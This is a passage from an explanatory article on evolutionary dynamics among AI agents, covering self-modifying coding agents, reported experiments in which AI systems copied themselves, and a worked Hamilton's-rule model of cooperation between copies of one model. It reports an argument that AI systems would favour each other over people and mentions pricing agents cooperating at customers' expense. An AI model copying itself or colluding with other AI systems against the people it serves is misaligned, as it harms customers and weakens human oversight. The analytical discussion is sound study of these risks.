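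The dispute over breeding is about the first and fourth. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry still classes this as breeding, because coding tests chosen by people largely determine which agents have offspring. Müller and colleagues consider such systems a step towards the ecosystem scenario. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, but accept that evolution did not produce this ability.

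### When copies meet copies

If payoffs do affect which agents spread, cooperation may benefit because so many agents are copies. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. With probability r, an agent meets another of its own kind. Otherwise, it meets a random member of the population, in which a share x cooperates.

A cooperator then has a cooperative partner with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector has one with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are

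- cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c
- defector: b(1 − r)x

The difference is rb − c, so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(rb − c)

Cooperation spreads when rb > c, however rare it is at first. For b = 3 and c = 1, r has to exceed one third. If r is 0.4 and 10 per cent of agents cooperate, cooperators earn 0.38 on average and defectors earn 0.18. If r is 0.2, cooperators earn −0.16 and defectors earn 0.24, so cooperation dies out.

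Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule, where r is the relatedness between animals. Hendrycks invokes it to argue that AI systems would favour each other over people, to whom they are not related. (He states the inequality the wrong way round, but his argument doesn't depend on that.)

r is positive only if copies of a model meet each other more often than they would by chance, for example because a firm uses one model for all its agents and they deal mostly with each other. A large market share alone does not make r positive. If a cooperative model runs 40 per cent of agents and everyone meets at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet it, so r is zero.

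Market share matters to a developer that can change every copy of its model at once. Suppose all agents defect, and then a developer whose model has a 40 per cent share makes every copy cooperate. Its agents' average payoff rises from 0 to 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2, so the developer is better off by that measure. But everyone else's agents now earn 1.2, so users who copy the highest earners would leave the cooperative model.

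The condition assumes that each agent always cooperates or always defects, but real agents can respond to what their partners do. It also treats r as fixed, although agents that can choose their partners may change it. Two copies of a model may behave differently because their prompts differ, so meeting a copy doesn't guarantee meeting a cooperator. The payoffs also exclude effects on people outside the game, such as the customers of shops whose pricing agents cooperate.
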